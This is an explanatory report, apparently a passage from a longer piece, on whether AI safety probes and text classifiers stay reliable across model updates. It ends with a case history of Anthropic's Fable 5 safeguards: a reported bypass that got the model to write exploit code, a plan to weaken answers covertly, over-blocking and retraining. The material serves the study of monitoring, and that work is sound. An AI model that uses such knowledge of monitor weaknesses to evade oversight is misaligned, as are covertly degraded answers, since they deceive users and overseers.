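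Unlabelled live traffic is a poor basis for setting the new threshold. One tested method sets it to flag the same share of traffic as before, which works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method adjusted as if the scores had shifted and raised the threshold too far. The true-positive rate fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. A more capable model could plausibly attract a larger share of harmful prompts.

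The stored set also has to resemble the traffic the threshold will be used on and be large enough. At Anthropic's target of 0.1%, a threshold based on 1,000 prompts would depend on the single highest score. A developer would need about 10,000 prompts to have ten scores above the threshold.

### Updates that damage the ranking

Resetting the threshold can't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that this happens often after some kinds of update. He trained linear probes on two open assistants, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that the model should refuse. He then tested the probes after twelve kinds of change to the models.

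Some of the changes were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, which the developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large. Each test in the table is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and random sample of the training data.

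| Type of update | Tests | Large drops in AUROC | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it apparently leaves most activations similar too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the behaviour, and nothing in the training keeps the activations close to those the probe was trained on. Merging the added weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself, not from how the developer runs the model.

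The damage also depends on what the probe detects. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for personal information but only 8% of those for requests that the model should refuse. The second figure is surprising because some of the fine-tuning directly trained the models' refusals, and it shows that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily damage the probe that detects it.

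The updated models usually retained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on them, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probes could use the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 tests that needed a repair, although he counted a repair as successful if it recovered as little as half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

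A developer who uses this repair still has to check the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it, AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Duan tested whether the probe still ranks prompts well, while Shire and Kim tested whether the old threshold still gives the old error rates. A probe can still rank prompts well after its error rates at the old threshold have changed. But Shire and Kim also measured AUROC and found almost no change, so the two studies do conflict on ranking.

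The difference in what the probes detect doesn't explain this. Duan's probes for personal information were especially fragile, but the probes for harmful requests also did badly, with 226 large drops. At most 16 of these could have followed quantisation, so at least 210 of the 420 fine-tuning tests, or at least half, showed a large drop.

The choice of layer probably explains some of the gap. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan combined results from six layers. Shire and Kim found that AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers, but in most of the cases where they checked this, the largest fall was below 0.05.

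Duan's probes also used the activations at the last token of the prompt instead of an average over tokens. When Shire and Kim tried the last token, one case had a drop of 0.048, close to a large one, but they had also chosen the layer again. Duan trained each probe on at most 700 examples, compared with 3,200 in the other study, so his probes may have relied more on accidental features of the old activations.

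The kind of update can't fully explain the difference either. Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments produced a median fall of about 0.009, while Duan's median was 0.037. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim say they can't tell which of these caused the difference.

A probe can still work after the activations change considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from base models to distilled successors, which developers train on the outputs of another model. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01. Shire and Kim report that the transferred probes nevertheless flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so here too the ranking held up better than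 the threshold.

### Research probes and production probes

All these experiments on model changes tested simple research probes on small public models, which had at most 9 billion parameters in Shire and Kim's study. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier, while Google's selected design combines tokens in a more complex way. These systems could be more or less sensitive to an update than the research probes. The problem isn't limited to linear probes, though. When Shire and Kim repeated part of their study with a small neural network, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of nine cases.

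Large developers can avoid the worst of these problems by fitting a new probe for each model, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers. Fitting a probe takes little compute if the training prompts are short, but each new probe needs its own threshold. In a system like Anthropic's, the developer would also have to check how much weight to give the probe's logit in the combined score.

An old probe is more likely to stay in place after a change that doesn't seem to create a new model, such as a small revision or a customer's fine-tune. Duan's results suggest that a quick check of the probe is usually enough after quantisation, but that fine-tuning requires a full test. Shire and Kim's results suggest that the test should always include the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

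Researchers are also trying to make probes less dependent on one set of weights. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how its activations relate to those of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Two models may have different activations for the same idea but similar relationships between inputs. Probes built this way lost less accuracy after model updates than ordinary ones, and some worked on independently trained models. Transfer was weaker for some poorly performing models and occasionally failed even when the new model's activations contained the information the probe needed.

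## Whether a text classifier carries over to another model's outputs

A text classifier takes only the guarded model's text as input, so developers can attach the same classifier to any model. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, point out that developers can add one to an existing system without retraining anything. There is some reason to expect the classifier to carry over, because an English sentence means the same thing whichever model wrote it. A frozen probe, by contrast, can fail after an update because its input numbers no longer mean the same thing. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends mandatory retraining after model updates for classifiers that use a model's embeddings, its numerical summaries of a text.

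A classifier that reads only single prompts performs identically when the guarded model changes, as long as the prompts stay the same. A classifier that reads outputs or whole exchanges has to judge the new model's answers, and only tests can show how well it does this. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the guarded model matters little, but they didn't test this by changing only the model.

### The same classifiers on eight models' answers

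She and colleagues collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. They added five related Wikipedia passages to each query, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Eight open models then answered the queries: three from the Llama 3 series, two versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. This produced 54,179 responses, slightly fewer than eight per query, because some queries were too long for some models.

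Five classifiers judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the two gpt-oss models with a Llama Guard prompt. The response was identical both times, so any change of verdict, which the researchers call a flip, came from the added passages.

The classifiers changed their verdicts on between 5% and 15% of responses, with an average of 8.4%. The least consistent was gpt-oss-20b, at about 15%. Among the Llama Guard models, version 4 was the most consistent and version 3 the least.

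The flip rate also varied with the model that wrote the response, and the ranking of the models differed between classifiers. Gemma 7B's responses caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20b. Clearer writing by Gemma wouldn't explain this, because it should have made all three classifiers steadier. The reversal suggests that each classifier reacts to different features of the text, although She and colleagues could not identify those features. A developer therefore can't test every classifier on one "difficult" model and assume that other models will be easier.

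A classifier may judge a new model's outputs differently partly because that model words the same help differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B gives different scores to paraphrases of the same answer.

### Unstable verdicts and wrong verdicts

A flip shows that a classifier is inconsistent, but not which of its two verdicts is correct. A classifier that called everything safe would never flip, but it would miss every unsafe output.

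To find out which flips were errors, She and colleagues labelled 30 from each classifier, 150 in total, all from responses to harmful queries. In 64% of them, the classifier had changed from a correct verdict to a wrong one. The proportion ranged from 24 of 30 for Llama Guard 4 to 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3. In this small sample, the passages changed Llama Guard 3's verdict from wrong to right more often than the reverse.

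The net loss of accuracy is the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the share of flips that are new errors and the share that are corrections. For gpt-oss-20b, 22 of the 30 labelled flips were new errors. Applying that share to its 15% flip rate gives about 11% of all verdicts becoming wrong and 4% becoming right, a net loss of about 7 percentage points. At the average flip rate and the average share of errors, the net loss is about 2.4 points.

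The researchers didn't label enough responses to calculate accuracy separately for each of the eight models. Their results show that a classifier's stability depends on which model wrote the text, but its error rates could still be similar across models.

### Accuracy on ten models' answers

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers' outputs with labels on responses from ten open models. The table shows F1 scores for five of the classifiers, each on the models where it did worst and best.

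| Classifier | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0% (OpenChat) | 88.9% (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) |

These gaps are weaker evidence against portability than they look, because F1 also depends on how many responses are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 responses are harmful, it makes 40 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, and its F1 is 84%. If only 10 are harmful, the same error rates give 8 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 59%. Llama 2 may have refused more requests than the other models, and that alone could explain much of the low scores on its responses.

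Llama Guard 2 beat Llama Guard 3 on Qwen's responses, 88.9% to 82.4%, but lost on Starling's, 82.0% to 91.2%. The share of harmful responses can't explain why the classifiers rank differently on different models, because all the classifiers judged the same responses from each model. This reversal agrees with those that She and colleagues found, although small samples could also produce it.

Liu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the verdicts into M groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

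ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over m = 1, …, M

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in group m, N is the total number, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A classifier that is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 56% of the time has an error of 39 points. Llama Guard 2's error was 5.8 points on Qwen's responses and 39.4 on Zephyr's. The same confidence score can therefore correspond to different accuracy for different guarded models, so it is risky to reuse one model's threshold for another.

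### Public tests and newly written prompts

A new model may also attract prompts that its classifier has never seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research. Every classifier was less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

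Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the new set's larger share of harmful prompts. By the paper's totals, 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A classifier that approves nearly everything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops when they make up a smaller share of the set. The third column below shows each classifier's estimated score on the new set if its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts had stayed the same. This assumes that its accuracy on harmless prompts was the same in both sets.

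| Classifier | Public prompts | New prompts, if only the mix had changed | New prompts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 91% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 85% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 83% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 66.2% | 52% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 52% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 59% | 51.0% |
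| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 57.5% | 38% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 51% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 27% | 24.8% |

The mix accounts for nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall. That classifier already missed most of the harmful public prompts, so it had little accuracy left to lose. Almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall comes from the mix, and a loss of about 57 points remains after accounting for it. The three classifiers that did best on the public prompts lost the most.

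Young considers two explanations for the remaining loss. The classifiers' training data may have included the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination), which would have inflated the public scores and hidden that the classifiers were weak all along. Or the classifiers may be able to judge blunt requests for malware but not a polite request for access to a vendor's database (distribution shift), in which case the public scores would be accurate for the kind of prompt they cover.

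Young's comparison can't separate contamination from prompt style, as he acknowledges, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in both respects. A test would need new prompts in the old, blunt style. If accuracy stayed high on them, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. His results for different public sources suggest that style matters. Error rates were between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench, whose requests are mostly direct, but about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks. All of these prompts were available for training, so contamination alone doesn't explain the difference.

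Classifiers and test sets can also define harm differently. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well existing classifiers judge whether a whole exchange is safe. They did poorly before fine-tuning, partly because several had learned to flag harmful prompts instead. Fine-tuning on the study's labels improved every classifier. Some of Young's new prompts raise the same problem. For example, a question about a company's vendor database is harmful only under some policies.

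### Reasoning, long answers and tool use

Newer models may also produce text in formats that were rare in the classifier's training data. Some write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents produce long records of tool calls. Kinds of harm that the training data did cover may then appear inside these unfamiliar formats.

The evidence on written reasoning comes mainly from PAN 2026, a set of public competitions in text analysis. In one task, entrants judged whether a model's reasoning in response to a query was safe. Condrey (2026, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for this task. The classifier's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was 0.834 on the validation data and 0.448 on the test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two classes were equally common.

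The validation data resembled the training data, but the test data differed in several ways. Training examples averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps in a single language, while test examples averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages. Any of these differences could have caused the fall. The result suggests that good validation scores may not carry over to different data, but it can't show how a classifier would handle a successor that reasons at greater length, because the test examples had shorter reasoning.

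Condrey's entry in a companion task, which was to tell AI-written solutions from human ones, shows how a classifier can come to depend on patterns typical of one model. The phrase "Final Answer:", which is typical of DeepSeek-R1, appeared in 93.6% of the training examples where he looked for it and in none of the test examples. A classifier that relied on this phrase would do well in validation, but the phrase would not help it on the test set. A safety classifier could learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on one model's usual way of refusing.

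For safety, Condrey got better results by asking two simpler questions, whether the query was harmful and whether the reasoning contained a refusal. He used Claude Sonnet for the first and a list of refusal phrases in 22 languages for the second. This raised the test score to 0.640 and didn't require training a classifier on the reasoning.

Length alone may matter less than expected. She et al. varied the number of passages in the query from one to ten. Most flips in the classifiers' verdicts occurred with just one passage, and further passages raised the flip rate by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points for most classifiers. But classifiers also have a hard limit on input length, and with eight passages, most queries exceeded Llama Guard 2's limit. These experiments lengthened the query, so they provide only indirect evidence about longer answers.

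Chat classifiers fail much more clearly on tool-use records. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent records. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 7.3%, so it caught only about 4% of the unsafe records, unless most of its flags were wrong. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 9.8%, compared with 65% to 86% on ordinary prompts and responses.

The researchers then trained the small Qwen3Guard to recognise the same harm in different forms. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, a record of one agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. They kept the original prompts and responses too. Besides the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss, which pulls different versions of one case together in the classifier's internal representation. For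 two versions i and p of the same case, it is:

L = −log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_a / τ)], summed over a

The vectors z represent the records, a runs over the other records in the batch, and τ controls how much weight the closest ones get. The loss is small when version i is closer to p than to records of other cases. A third loss compares the classifier's confidence on one version with how well it classifies the others, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

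The resulting classifier, UniGuard, scored 66.4% on ATBench, and its average F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the two extra losses reached 46.7%, so the new examples alone account for about 37 of the 57 points gained. Lack of exposure to such records seems to have been a large part of the original problem.

UniGuard's F1 score can still be misleading, because a classifier that flagged every record in ATBench would score 66.7% if half of the records are unsafe. A developer would need to know UniGuard's false-positive rate before using it to block agents. The training records are also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the classifier can handle entirely new tools or types of harm.

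The chat classifiers probably score low on ATBench both because the format is unfamiliar and because their taxonomies don't cover some of the harmful actions in it.

### The missing experiment

To test portability directly, researchers would freeze one text classifier's weights and threshold, send the same prompts to successive releases of one model family, and have people label the answers. They would then compare the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates across releases. No published study appears to have done this.

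The closest small experiment is in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026). The researchers edited some of Qwen2-7B's weights to make it less toxic, and compared a safety classifier's verdicts with human labels before and after the edit. For English responses, the classifier agreed with the human labels 96% of the time both before and after. But it flagged 84 responses as unsafe before the edit and 7 afterwards, while people labelled 88 and 3 as unsafe. At least four of the seven later flags must therefore have been wrong, despite the high overall agreement. Three unsafe responses are also far too few to measure the true-positive rate.

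If newer releases refused more often, researchers would have to keep sampling, or use jailbreaks, until they had enough harmful answers from each release. With 200 harmful answers per release, they could usually detect a fall in the classifier's true-positive rate from 80% to 70%. Detecting a change in a small false-positive rate takes much larger samples. With 10,000 harmless answers per release, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase the number of flags from about 10 to about 20, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

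Human labels matter because an AI judge could itself change the measured results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Anthropic's Sonnet model twelve differently worded judging prompts. The measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily hide a real change in the classifier's performance or be mistaken for one. Labelers should also not know which release wrote the answers or how the classifier judged them.

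She and her colleagues have already collected answers to the same queries from eight models, including Llama 3 8B and its successor Llama 3.1 8B, and versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. Labelling a sample of those answers would be an inexpensive first step, but the queries are all harmful, so researchers would have to add harmless ones. If the classifier's error rates changed between the older and newer models, researchers could rewrite the newer model's answers in the older model's style and run the classifier again. The cause would probably be style if the error rates returned to their old values, and content if they didn't.

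## When a classifier has to be retrained

A developer may have to replace a classifier even when the guarded model stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, then gave it a new cybersecurity classifier on 1 July and a new biology classifier on 6 August, without announcing any change to the model. The July update followed a successful attack on the safeguards, and the August one followed complaints that they blocked too many harmless questions.

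### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the same model under two names. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Any difference in what the two products will do therefore comes from the safeguards.

The new classifiers announced for Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting many of a model's answers to train a competing model. When one of them flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Programmers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

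Earlier Claude models had a classifier for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic kept it for Fable 5 and added a much broader one because it was no longer sure that the narrow set was enough. It was concerned about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and the new model was better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Even if the old classifier still applied its rules accurately, the rules were now too narrow for the model.

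According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products, the cybersecurity safeguard is a cascade of a probe and a text classifier, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, jailbreak-style versions of those exchanges, and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns, so the model had usually done some work on the task by then.

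### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping other companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips and writing software to train one model across many computers. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up competitors whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

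Anthropic did not intend to tell users when this safeguard was active. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), quotes the original system card, which stated that in these cases Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, rather than fall back to a different model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), quotes a passage listing the possible methods: changing the prompt, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

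Anthropic dropped the plan after about a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. On the evening of 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas.

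This reversal changed what happens after a flag, which a developer can do without retraining the classifier. It also made later retraining easier. A user who gets a quietly weakened answer doesn't know that a classifier made a mistake, and so doesn't report it. Visible fallbacks let users report wrong flags, and Anthropic asks for these reports to help narrow its safeguards.

### The bypass and the July classifier

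On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The US government had applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and the company could not check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

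Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon technique got requests inside this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

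The margin makes a small failure less harmful but harder to explain to outsiders, who see only that the model did something its safeguards normally block. They have to rely on further tests to learn whether that behaviour was dangerous, and here Anthropic ran those tests itself.

Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if other models can do the same work. Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, because the bypass had led to its two newest models being taken off the market.

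The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the new version blocks this specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also cites Anthropic as the source for CAISI's view.

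Anthropic doesn't say which stage of the cascade failed. If it was the probe, the company would have had to refit it or lower its threshold, and a lower threshold sends more traffic to the text classifier.

### The August biology rules

Biology users had the opposite problem, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The day after the launch, a reporter for Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, although the model soon answered it normally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

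Anthropic had expected this. At the launch, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

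For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through far more often, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

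Raising the threshold might not have achieved this. If Anthropic had trained the old classifier to block biology in general, a schoolchild's question about proteins could have scored as high as a question about modifying a virus. No threshold can separate two requests with the same score, so the developer first has to retrain the classifier to score them differently.

### Benchmarks that measure two models

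Organisations that test AI models also complained that they couldn't tell how good Fable 5 was. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, found that about 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

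Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond. The model got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals counted them as failures. Opus 4.8 had supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that many. These are ordinary science questions of the kind researchers use to compare models.

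According to the article, Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so any score for the complete product may become outdated. A tester who repeated the GPQA test after the August update could get a different result from the same model. For a score to be reproducible, testers would have to report the versions of both the classifier and the model.

### New models in September

Anthropic replaced the guarded model on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1. In tests without safeguards, the new model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the new model remains below the company's next risk level for biology, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards in that area.

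The cybersecurity classifiers did change for Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in the source code that programmers write but not in the compiled programs that computers run. Defenders usually have their own source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin because the model is more capable. As a result, the safeguards block harmless work less often than Fable 5's did but more often than Opus 5's.

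To measure this, Anthropic took cybersecurity conversations from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model select the purely defensive ones, and compared how many of these each newer model's safeguards blocked. Using the same conversations for every model makes the comparison fair, but people may bring harder or longer tasks to Fable 5.1 than they brought to Opus 4.7, and the false-positive rate on those tasks could differ.

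The fallback model has changed too. Anthropic's help page on model switching in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology but still lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The page doesn't explain the difference, but the Firefox test suggests a reason. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Sending a flagged hacking request to Opus 5 would therefore give an attacker much more help, even if the classifier had worked perfectly. A developer that upgrades the fallback model has to check how much help the new one would give, as carefully as it would check a new classifier.

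Later in September, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers like those of Fable 5, extending a classifier design from its most capable line of models to a cheaper line that was catching up in capability.

OpenAI also adapts its safeguards to the user. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through an access programme called Daybreak. In June, Axios had described a similar arrangement for OpenAI's earlier cyber-capable models, with unrestricted access only for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

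Anthropic gives the less restricted product its own name, Mythos, while OpenAI uses one name for all users. Both developers have to maintain several sets of rules for one model. Mythos 5 launched with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, but Mythos 5.1 has safeguards for life scientists that are designed for professional research. A classifier that gives only one verdict needs a separate version for each set of rules, unlike OpenAI's reasoning monitor.

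### What the percentages measure

Anthropic has published four percentages about these safeguards. They measure different things, and none is a false-positive or true-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

| Figure | What it counts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (June) | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered | How many of the flags were wrong |
| Over 99% (July) | Blocked attempts with the one reported technique | How many attempts with other techniques get through |
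| About 85% (August) | Reduction in biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's testing | Whether more dangerous requests now get through |
| About 60% (September) | Reduction in cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | How much of it comes from looser rules |

The June figure covers both correct and incorrect flags. Anthropic published it on launch day, so the data must come from before most people could use the model. A rate per session is also much higher than a rate per request. If a session has 20 requests and each has a 0.25% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions contain at least one. The average also doesn't describe any particular group of users. Someone who used Fable 5 only to write marketing copy may never have seen a fallback, while a biologist could hardly avoid them.

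The August figure does not rule out a loss of protection. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 100 of which were dual-use or harmful, an 85% reduction would leave 150 flags, and the new classifier could still catch all 100. But if 200 of the original requests were dual-use or harmful, at least 50 of them would now get through. Anthropic has not published the share of flagged requests that were dual-use or harmful, and its statement that the new classifier still "generally" flags such requests doesn't give a rate.

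In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) described the 85% differently, as a reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower claim than a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, and more reassuring because it covers only mistaken flags.

The same announcement's summary refers to 60% fewer false positives, but a later passage refers to 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 may now search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocking such a search was correct under the old rules, so permitting it reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

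The definition of a false positive also affects what users pay. If a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier AI development blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges for it because, it says, false-positive rates are lowest in these areas. A virologist whose legitimate research question triggers the biology classifier might call that a false positive, but Anthropic intends to block such questions, so it presumably doesn't.

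### New threshold, new data or new base model

The history of Fable 5 includes four different reasons for changing a classifier.

| Reason | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack | The bypass reported in June | Retrain on examples of the attack |
| Too many false positives | Blocked questions about everyday biology | Rewrite the rules and retrain, or raise the threshold |
| A new area of risk | Help with frontier AI development | Write new rules, then train on new data |
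| A more dangerous model | Broader biology rules for Fable 5 than for earlier models | Lower the threshold, or broaden the rules and retrain |

Moving the threshold is the quickest change because the classifier's weights stay the same. It works when the classifier already ranks requests well but the developer wants a different balance between missed harm and false flags. In the invented example of shifted probe scores, a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the developer wants to halve the misses for a more dangerous model, lowering the threshold to about 1.85 does so but raises false flags to 3.2% of harmless requests.

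Changing the threshold fails when a jailbreak disguises harmful requests well. Suppose a new jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request by 2. At the original threshold, the classifier catches only about 9% of them. Catching 75% again would require lowering the threshold to 0.33, which would flag 37% of harmless requests. Retraining can teach the classifier to recognise the disguise, so that these requests score high again and the threshold can stay where it was.

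Developers also retrain a classifier on new data when the rules change. However, retraining changes the scores of requests unrelated to the problem being fixed. After the July update, for example, the classifier wrongly flagged more routine coding requests. The developer therefore has to set the threshold again, repeat the old tests and run new ones.

Replacing the base model takes the most work, because the developer has to train the new classifier from the beginning. It makes sense when more training examples can't solve the problem, such as when the classifier lacks enough chemistry knowledge or can't process images. It also makes sense when a newer base model would need less computing power. Anthropic has not said whether any of the updates to Fable 5's classifiers included a new base model.

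### Learning from a few attacks

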